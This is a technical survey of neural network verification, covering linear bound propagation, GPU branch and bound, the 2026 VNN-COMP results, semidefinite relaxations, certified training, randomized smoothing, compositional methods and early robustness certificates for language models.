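A verifier can give a local or global guarantee for every input in a region only if it can finish checking the network in the time allowed. In 2017, Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks of several hundred neurons. By 2026, verifiers were proving properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (its weights and biases). This progress came largely from moving away from the simplex method. The leading verifiers now combine branch and bound with bound propagation that uses straight lines instead of plain intervals, and they run both on graphics processors (GPUs).

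### Bounding a network with straight lines

Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, so the neuron is unstable. Its output then satisfies

λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper line is the same as in the earlier two-neuron example. The lower line passes through the origin and never rises above the graph, whichever λ the verifier picks. A stable neuron needs no relaxation, because its output is exactly z or exactly 0.

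To find a lower bound on the network's output, the verifier works backwards from the last layer. The output is a weighted sum of neurons. The verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a linear expression in the sums of that layer, which are themselves weighted sums of the neurons one layer earlier. After repeating the step for every layer, only the inputs are left:

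y ≥ c + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ

On an L∞ ball of radius ε, the right-hand side is smallest when every input moves by ε in the harmful direction. This minimum is the right-hand side's value at the centre minus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). If this minimum is above zero, y is positive throughout the ball. The same procedure gives the limits l and u of the hidden neurons, treating each neuron in turn as an output.

This method is called CROWN. It proves without a split that the earlier network, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), is positive for x between −1 and 1. The upper lines of the two neurons add up to 1, so y ≥ 0.5.

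CROWN can still fail on a property that is obviously true. Let y = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x), where two separate neurons happen to compute the same thing. The output is 0.25 for every x. The first neuron has a negative weight and gets the upper line, while the second gets the lower line:

y ≥ 0.25 − (x + 1)/2 + λx = −0.25 + (λ − ½)x

With λ = 0 or λ = 1, the right-hand side falls to −0.75 at one end of the range. With λ = ½, x cancels and the bound is −0.25, the tightest possible with any slope. At x = 0, the relaxation allows the first neuron to return 0.5 while the second returns 0, because it doesn't require their outputs to be equal.

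Splitting the first neuron into two cases fixes this. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron returns exactly x and the second at least x (using λ = 1), so y is at least 0.25. If x ≤ 0, the first returns 0 and the second at least 0, so y is again at least 0.25. Exact duplicates are probably rare in trained networks, but neurons in the same layer share their inputs, and the relaxation gets looser with every dependence it leaves out.

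### Branch and bound on a GPU

The strongest verifier of recent years, α,β-CROWN, adds several techniques to this backward pass. The first is α-CROWN. Instead of setting each slope λ by a fixed rule, as CROWN does, it tunes all the slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible, much as training tunes a network's weights. In the last example, this could raise the bound from −0.75 to −0.25. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop tuning at any time, though the bound may then be looser.

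If the bound is still below zero, branch and bound takes over:

1. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and makes two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
2. It computes a new bound for each subproblem and discards those whose bound is above zero.
3. It splits the remaining subproblems in the same way.
4. It stops when no subproblems are left, which completes the proof, or when it finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

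Reluplex also split on neurons, but it used linear programming to examine each subproblem. A backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for many subproblems at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that the library underneath α,β-CROWN can process up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems in a single batch.

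β-CROWN makes the bounds take account of the splits. Take the network y = 0.25 + ReLU(x), again with x between −1 and 1. In the branch where the neuron is active, y equals 0.25 + x. A backward pass that minimises this over the whole input range gets −0.75, at x = −1, although that input doesn't belong to the branch. Since x is at least 0 in the branch, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the value there, so

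y ≥ 0.25 + x − βx

is also a valid bound. With β = 1 it gives 0.25. With one input, the verifier could simply have cut the range at 0. But the sum inside a hidden neuron usually depends on many inputs, so the assumption about its sign cuts through the perturbation ball at an angle. β-CROWN gives each split its own β and tunes it together with the slopes, which avoids solving a linear program for each branch.

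Cutting planes are extra inequalities that hold for every real input but rule out some of the impossible cases a relaxation allows. In the example with duplicate neurons, the inequality "the first neuron's output is at most the second's" would raise the bound from −0.25 to 0.25 without splitting. The BICCOS method derives such inequalities from the search. In the earlier example of a conflict clause, neuron 3 cannot be active while neuron 17 is inactive. If s₃ and s₁₇ are 1 for active and 0 for inactive, then s₃ ≤ s₁₇ must hold in the rest of the search. Unlike a clause, this inequality can also tighten the bounds in branches where the verifier has not split on either neuron, because the relaxation allows s₃ and s₁₇ to take values between 0 and 1.

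In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which can remove the part of a subproblem that is already proved, whereas ordinary branch and bound keeps or discards the whole subproblem. Suppose two inputs range from 0 to 1, and the backward pass gives y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. A violation (y ≤ 0) is then possible only where x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.5, so the verifier can shrink both ranges to [0, 0.5] and continue with a quarter of the original area. Smaller ranges also tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the team reports that this cut problem size and running time by more than half on networks used to prove that a controller is stable.

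### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, is the main public comparison of these tools. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and the leading entrants all chose one with a single 24-gigabyte GPU. Each query consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The limit is typically a few minutes at most, because all the queries in a benchmark are normally supposed to fit into six hours. Proofs and counterexamples earn the same number of points, wrong answers lose far more, and unanswered queries earn nothing. Tools get no extra points for answering before the time limit. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others are scored in proportion to their points.

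Benchmarks enter the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for them. In 2026 there were 24, with 3,373 queries in total. The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for five of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Approach | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | several kinds of bounds, branch and bound | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) |
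| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | DPLL(T) with bound propagation | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) |
| SuperSimple | attack, then α-CROWN without splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) |

The totals are weighted towards small networks, since almost a third of the queries come from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the queries, and NeuralSAT moves ahead of PyRAT, with 1,674 solved against 1,632. NeuralSAT's result shows that an SMT-style search can still compete when it uses GPU bound propagation instead of simplex.

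SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that serves as a baseline, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mostly with proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple solved nothing on eight benchmarks, and the designers of some others had removed the queries that CROWN could prove by itself. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 queries, so that benchmark is no longer very useful for evaluating the best search methods.

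Vibecheck came second in its first year and was best or joint best on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Wehbe and Bak say it combines known techniques, including zonotopes, integer programming and slopes tuned as in α-CROWN, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they call "maybe new". α,β-CROWN, which has won every year since 2021, was developed over a long series of research papers. Vibecheck therefore shows how quickly a coding agent can help turn published ideas into a competitive verifier, but it's weaker evidence that the underlying search problem has become easier.

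Marabou, the main simplex-based verifier, is not on the list of entrants for 2025 or 2026, so the competition results don't show how it currently compares with the GPU tools.

The scores don't measure progress from year to year either. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, and each score depends on how well the best tool did. Participants also help select the benchmarks by proposing them and voting. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24, and Bak's group proposed several others, including VGG16. Developers may adjust their tools to each benchmark, so a newcomer using the same software might solve fewer queries.

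ACAS Xu is an exception, because its networks and properties have stayed the same since 2017. Reluplex took days on one of these properties and still timed out on some networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries, which include that property on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Going from days to minutes on the same problem is clear progress, though newer hardware accounts for some of the difference.

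### What the parameter count hides

The size of the largest network that a tool can verify is a poor measure of this progress, because the number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks show this. The third column gives the effective input dimension.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
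| Generated road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input square into small pieces instead of splitting on neurons. Many of the parameters are also zeros, because the networks' designer stacked their separate paths into ordinary layers so that more tools could read the files.

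The road-image networks have up to 68 million parameters and five inputs. One input sets the distance to a vehicle, and the other four control the surroundings. A generator turns these five numbers into an image, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The image has thousands of colour values, but all of them depend on the five inputs.

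The vision transformers have roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the largest of these networks, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 queries unsolved. All 3,072 colour values of the image can vary, though only by 1/255. The CIFAR-100 classifiers have as many inputs and over 30 times as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved more of their queries. Differences in how the designers selected the images may explain part of this gap. Another part probably arises because a transformer multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input. A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but splitting the range of a product only tightens its relaxation, so the verifier may have to split it repeatedly.

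The figure of 123 comes from a difficult set of queries, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a simple version of CROWN could handle. They had also removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries, in little more than a second each, but the benchmark has so few known counterexamples that it could hardly reveal a mistake in those proofs.

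The traffic-sign networks are difficult for another reason. Much of their arithmetic uses only the values −1 and 1, which saves energy in a car. Their activation function jumps between the two, and straight lines approximate a jump badly. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, but no tool proved that any property held.

In large input spaces, counterexamples are much easier to find than proofs. Another aerospace benchmark has 1.2 million varying inputs, and four tools found counterexamples for all six of its queries.

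### VGG16

VGG16 has the most parameters of any network in the 2026 competition. It classifies ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so it has 150,528 inputs. The benchmark's 18 queries change randomly chosen pixels, from a single pixel to the whole image.

The first proofs covered only small parts of the input space. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) proved VGG16 and the larger VGG19 robust for small input sets. An attack first produced an altered image that fooled the network, and the verifier then considered images between the original and the altered one. These images lie along a single line, so only one quantity varies, even though every pixel may change.

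*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* describes queries that change up to about 95,000 inputs. The designer left out changes to the whole image because the program that read the specification files couldn't handle them. The 2026 description includes queries that change all 150,528 inputs.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in 2026, so its proofs cover every perturbation size in the benchmark, including the whole image. Fifteen proofs took 9 to 26 seconds each, and the other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The competition report lists the times by query number, without the number of changed pixels. The three slow queries are presumably among those with the largest perturbations, but the published times don't establish this.

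These results show that having 138 million parameters does not by itself prevent a proof. They don't show that VGG16 is robust at a useful radius. The benchmark's description gives the number of inputs that change but not ε, the limit on how much each may change, and a very small ε would leave few neurons to split on.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) had earlier used linear bounds, without any search, to prove robustness for 651 of 768 images on another large network, which had 311,000 neurons. The median time was 11.7 seconds. A verifier based on intervals proved none of the images robust. The network had gone through adversarial training, and the radius was only 1/500, about a sixteenth of the 8/255 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

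### More GPUs

If one GPU can verify VGG16, several might be able to verify much larger networks, depending on what limits the verifier. The network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds have to fit into memory before the verifier can compute any bound. For a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models and tested them on two GPUs. One of them, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficients between the GPUs. It reduced peak memory for a layer of that size from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. To avoid sending data between the GPUs, their version uses plain intervals for some of the hidden neurons. This changed the bounds by less than a millionth on a small digit classifier, but by up to 5.6 on a deeper one and up to 792 on the deepest.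 All of these bounds were valid, but bounds that are off by hundreds are unlikely to prove anything.

The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. The GPUs reassemble each layer's weights just before using them and free the memory right after. The calculation doesn't change, so the bounds were identical to those from one GPU. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks when the verifier computed bounds without splitting.

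The memory saving disappeared once branch and bound started. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, peak memory use was 1,537 megabytes when running on one GPU and 1,541 megabytes per GPU when running on two. Nearly all of this memory held the adjustable slopes, because each subproblem needs its own and a batch contained up to 4,096 subproblems.

The technique helps when a network's weights are too large for one GPU, but it doesn't shorten the search. In these tests, both GPUs worked on the same subproblems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave dividing the slopes between GPUs and giving each GPU a different part of the search to future work. Dividing the search would save time, but in the worst case 1,000 GPUs would get only about ten levels of splits deeper than one GPU.

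### Can search keep pace?

Researchers who expect exact verification to keep up with larger networks can point out that the exponential worst case has been known since 2017 and hasn't stopped progress. Better bounds help more than faster hardware, because they make the search tree shallower. If a verifier discards branches after 20 splits instead of 30, a full tree becomes about 1,000 times smaller. On competition benchmarks designed to be difficult, four tools solved all 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks, and two solved all 120 queries in ReluSplitter, where a program adds unstable neurons. Vibecheck suggests that developing verifiers will also take less human work from now on.

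Sceptics can reply that the competition mostly contains networks that somebody expected a verifier to handle. The transformer benchmark's designers say they made their networks shallow and narrow because verification is difficult. These networks have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95% for the ordinary network on RobustBench. Even so, α,β-CROWN couldn't solve more than a third of the queries at a radius of 1/255. A larger radius or a deeper network would make the search longer.

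A query with few inputs isn't necessarily easy either. One benchmark tests whether a controller for a flying robot is stable, and only six inputs vary. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of its true properties, and no other tool proved any of them. This may be evidence that better methods can solve such problems, but it also means that progress on them currently depends on two tools.

None of these results includes an exact proof for a large network at the radii used to compare robustness, so the evidence so far supports the sceptics on that case. But the optimists are right that size alone doesn't rule out exact verification. It already works for very large networks when few inputs vary or the perturbation is small, which covers some real control systems.

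The best existing test of further progress is a benchmark Konstantin Kaulen proposed for 2026, which uses six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The benchmark uses ten images for each classifier: two that α,β-CROWN solved within 10 seconds, two that took up to 100, three that took up to 1,000, and three it couldn't solve. In the competition, which allowed an average of six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 queries, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. Kaulen chose the images using α,β-CROWN's running times, which may affect how the other tools compare with it. But if the organisers keep the same queries, time limits and hardware, later results will show whether search is improving. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include benchmarks for tracking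 progress from year to year.

Testing whether verifiers keep pace with growing networks would require a series of networks of increasing size rather than a fixed set. The networks would all be trained in the same way on the same data, and tested with a fixed ε on randomly chosen images. Each would also need a minimum accuracy, because a network can be locally robust and still mislabel images. Researchers would report each year the largest network for which a verifier can settle, say, 95% of the images within an hour each. Kaulen's six classifiers include three pairs that differ only in width, which could be the start of such a series.

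## Are weaker guarantees or easier-to-verify networks a better route?

Exact verifiers spend most of their time searching because they must give a definite answer about the network as trained. Researchers can avoid much of this search by relaxing one of these requirements. Some let the verifier leave some queries undecided, or train networks that need less searching. Others prove a property of a noisy version of the classifier, or break one large query into smaller ones.

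### The gap that better optimisation cannot close

The simplest option is to compute bounds once and stop, as SuperSimple does. The verifier remains sound but leaves many more queries undecided.

Tuning the bounds more carefully helps only up to a point. For example, suppose two neurons compute a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. If both neurons are active, a + b equals 2x₁. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. In every case, a + b is at most 2.

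Each weighted sum ranges from −2 to 2, so the usual upper lines are a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding them gives a + b ≤ x₁ + 2, which can reach 3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the upper bound for each neuron is 1.5, but both return 1.

No better line exists for either neuron, because a convex relaxation must contain both ends of the ReLU's graph and therefore the straight line between them. Shmuel and Katz call this limit on single-neuron methods the convex relaxation barrier. Their method adds joint inequalities for a few small groups of neurons, and an inequality of this kind, a + b ≤ 2, closes the gap in this example.

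### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation covers all pairs of neurons at once, so nobody has to choose the groups. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains how to build one. A neuron with sum z and result r obeys the ReLU exactly when

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0

The last condition contains products, so the method introduces a table with an entry for every product of two quantities, such as ab or x₁a. All the conditions are linear in these entries. If the table came from actual values of the quantities, each entry would be the product of two numbers from the same list, but requiring this would make the problem as hard as the original. The relaxation requires only that the table be positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of the quantities, computed from the table, is not negative.

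In the two-neuron example, this lowers the bound from 3 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The improvement takes a lot of memory, because the number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons.

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter version called the doubly non-negative relaxation. This relaxation describes each neuron by two non-negative numbers, r and s = r − z, and requires every product of such numbers in the table to be non-negative too. This rules out the solution behind the bound of 2.41, in which the product of the two neurons' s values is about −0.21.

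The researchers tested their method on networks with random weights. On 100 networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the method's bound matched the exact answer in 95% of queries, while the ordinary semidefinite relaxation left large gaps. They also tested wider and deeper networks, though the deeper ones had only four neurons per layer. The ordinary bounds became looser as the networks grew, but the new ones stayed tight in most cases.

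These networks are tiny, and a standard solver for the new relaxation ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. Zhang and colleagues avoid storing the full table by writing it as the product of two much thinner ones. The search for these thinner tables can stop at a solution that isn't the best one, and the value there is not a valid bound. They therefore check whether each solution is the best one, but the check currently requires solving another semidefinite problem as large as the original. Until someone finds a faster check, the method can't provide sound bounds for much larger networks. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the relaxation stays tight on larger, trained networks.

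### Training networks to be verifiable

Designers can also train a network so that loose bounds are good enough. The basic method uses interval bound propagation during training:

1. For each training image, the program passes the whole perturbation ball through the network as intervals.
2. It takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label.
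3. It computes the usual training loss from these worst-case scores and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Computing with intervals is fast enough for this. At each layer, the program multiplies the centre of each interval by the weights and its half-width by the absolute values of the weights. This takes about twice as long as running the network normally.

The training can make a network easier to verify without changing what it computes. Take the earlier network with two duplicate neurons, and give their outputs weights of −w and w:

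y = 0.25 − w·ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(x)

The output y is 0.25 for any value of w, but for x between −1 and 1, the intervals only show that y lies between 0.25 − w and 0.25 + w. With w = 1, the lower bound is −0.75. Training reduces w, and once w is below 0.25, the intervals alone are enough to prove that y is positive.

Useful networks also subtract one neuron's output from another's, for example to detect an edge between light and dark areas. Interval training discourages this too, because the widths of the two intervals add up even when the values partly cancel. The network then has fewer ways to tell images apart, which reduces its accuracy.

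The interval loss overestimates the worst case, whereas the loss on images altered by an attack usually underestimates it. MTL-IBP, a newer training method, mixes the two:

loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure interval training. If the attack loss is 0.5 and the interval loss is 3, α = 0.1 gives a combined loss of 0.75. A lower α usually preserves more accuracy but makes the network harder to verify.

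Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six classifiers used in the competition benchmark for tracking progress. Ladner and colleagues report the classifiers' accuracy and how many test images α,β-CROWN could decide within 1,000 seconds each. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, giving an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

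| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
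| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The two classifiers trained for 8/255 label about 57% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinarily trained network.

The training doesn't remove the need for search either. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which used about 35 days of computing in total. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may still be more robust, because the verifier left so many of its images undecided. Kaulen argues that better training will have limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing.

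Timeouts were rarest at 8/255, where accuracy fell most. Training for a larger radius probably pushes more neurons into a fixed state, which makes proofs easier but leaves the network less able to distinguish between images.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. This method doesn't require analysing the network's neurons.

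Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and the base classifier gives A to a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. An attacker who moves the input by a vector δ shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. The distribution at right angles to δ stays the same, so the change in a point's likelihood depends only on its position along δ. Points further in that direction become more likely, and points further back become less likely.

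The attacker gains most if the base classifier gives A to exactly those points that lose the most probability. These are all the points behind some flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Since A starts with probability p, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. After the move, the probability of A is

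Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In randomized smoothing, a base classifier labels many copies of an input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and the majority label wins. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, it keeps more than half of them after any change δ to the input whose L2 length is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The vote therefore cannot change within this radius for any base classifier with the same p. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.13 for p = 0.6, 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

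Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error has the same form, but it is only approximate for an ordinary network. Smoothing turns it into a guarantee, but only for the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, so the base classifier may still have an adversarial example very close to the image.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. If all 100,000 copies get label A, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Taking a thousand times as many samples would raise the radius only to about 5.3σ. At this confidence level, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

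The method only has to run the network, so it works on large ones. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of ImageNet test photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Their system combined existing models with hundreds of millions of parameters.

An L2 radius of 0.5 allows only tiny changes when they are spread across a whole image. If all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph change equally, each can move by only about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file, although a single colour value could change by half its range if the others stayed fixed. The 71% is therefore not comparable with results for L∞ changes of 8/255.

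Smoothing also makes the classifier slower, since a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes 100 seconds at 1,000 images per second. A vote without a certificate needs fewer copies. Adding more noise can increase the radius, but it hides detail, so the classifier makes more mistakes.

### Merging neurons and dividing networks

Another approach is to verify a smaller network that stands in for the original. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) builds one by merging neurons so that the output can only stay the same or increase. For example, let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.8x), with x between 0 and 1. Both neurons can only raise the output. Replacing them with one neuron that has the larger incoming weight and the sum of the outgoing weights gives 2·ReLU(x), which is never below y.

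To prove that y stays below 2.5, a proof for the smaller network is enough, because its output never exceeds 2. If the limit is 1.9, the smaller network exceeds it at x = 1, but the original outputs only 1.8 there. The counterexample doesn't hold for the original network, so the method splits the merged neuron back up and retries. In most of the paper's experiments, Marabou did significantly better with abstraction than without it. The method can always return to the original network if it has to, so the only loss is the time spent on failed attempts.

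*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes making such results checkable with a two-part proof. One part shows that the property holds for the small network, and the other shows that the small network covers everything the original can do.

Verifiers can also divide a network into consecutive parts. If the first part maps every allowed input to a point in some set I, and the second part gives an acceptable output for every point in I, the whole network satisfies the property. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, because each proof guarantees what the next one assumes. Finding I is difficult because it must be large enough for the first proof to succeed but small enough for the second.

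*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for I in a tool called CoVeNN. In the paper's example, the first part of the network ends in two neurons. Ordinary bounds place these within ±5 and ±10, which is too loose for the second proof. Running the network on chosen inputs finds only values within ±2 and ±4, which is probably too narrow. CoVeNN tries intermediate bounds of ±3 and ±5, but the verifier can't prove that the neurons stay within them. The failed attempt still produces valid bounds of ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough to complete the proof.

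The researchers generated 20 robustness queries for each of seven networks. Three are autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. For these, the query is whether the reconstruction stays close to the original. The other four networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Each query had a one-hour limit on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Parameters | Proved by NeuralSAT | Proved by CoVeNN with NeuralSAT |
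|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 39,000 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 230,000 | 0 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 348,000 | 0 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 706,000 | 0 | 13 |

CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties, compared with 14 for NeuralSAT alone and 11 for α,β-CROWN, which the researchers ran without the expert tuning its developers use in competitions. Most of the gain comes from needing less memory, since the ordinary verifiers often ran out of memory on the deeper networks. Without the step that refines I, CoVeNN proved 45 properties. On ResNet36 it proved 13 with or without that step, so dividing the network was enough there.

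Dividing the network loses information, because I is a box and so doesn't capture how the neurons' values depend on each other. CoVeNN also returns only "proved" or "unknown", never a counterexample. ResNet36 has over a million neurons but only about a two-hundredth as many parameters as VGG16.

### What anyone has proved about language models

Language models raise most of these difficulties at once. They are large and deep, they multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, and they choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a long list. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 124 million parameters and chooses among 50,257 tokens.

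*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether this version of GPT-2 keeps the same most likely next token when its input embeddings change slightly. The method replaces the network near one input with a linear approximation, then allows for the approximation's error. It certified 20 of 50 samples for changes within a radius of 0.002.

These certificates are not proofs, however, because the error allowance is an estimate multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54%, but some of its results were unsound. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no unsound results in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a much smaller model. This is good evidence that the method usually works, but the error on another input could still exceed the allowance.

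*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies sound verification to individual layers instead. Researchers often try to understand a language model by training a simpler network to imitate one of its layers, then checking which of the simpler network's features are active. Ladner and Althoff bound how far the imitation can be from the original layer when synonyms replace words in a sentence. For each word, they take the smallest convex region containing the embeddings of all its synonyms.

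In the first layer of GPT-2, the verifier could typically bound the error of one kind of imitation below 1 for every number in the layer. This bound is weak because replacing words with synonyms can change the model's own values by about as much. The error grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one imitation network with the verifier in mind reduced the bound by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest.

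GPT-2 isn't very robust, which limits what any verifier could prove about it. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases. Ladner and Althoff ran attacks on imitation networks for five models with up to about 2 billion parameters. But they report that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they build a new set of values at each layer instead of following the input set through the whole model. Their bounds therefore don't combine into a guarantee for the model's answer.

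Longer texts take longer to verify. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports times for a small recurrent network, which reads one token at a time. With a single token allowed to change, computing one zonotope bound took 0.09 seconds when that token was 16 tokens from the end of the text and 8.3 seconds when it was 1,024 tokens away.

Smoothing doesn't have this problem, because it only needs the model's answers. For text, it can add noise by deleting words at random. Suppose each copy of a 20-word sentence keeps five random words, and an attacker replaces one word. Only 25% of the copies contain the replaced word, so a label with more than 75% of the votes keeps its majority. If the attacker replaces two words, 45% of the copies contain at least one of them, and the label needs about 95% of the votes. If the attacker replaces three, 60% of the copies are affected,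 so even a label with all the votes could lose its majority.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods based on word deletion or simple denoising for their loose robustness bounds. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts smoothing to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. In all these cases, the guarantee covers a vote on a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a review is positive, but not the free text that a chatbot writes.

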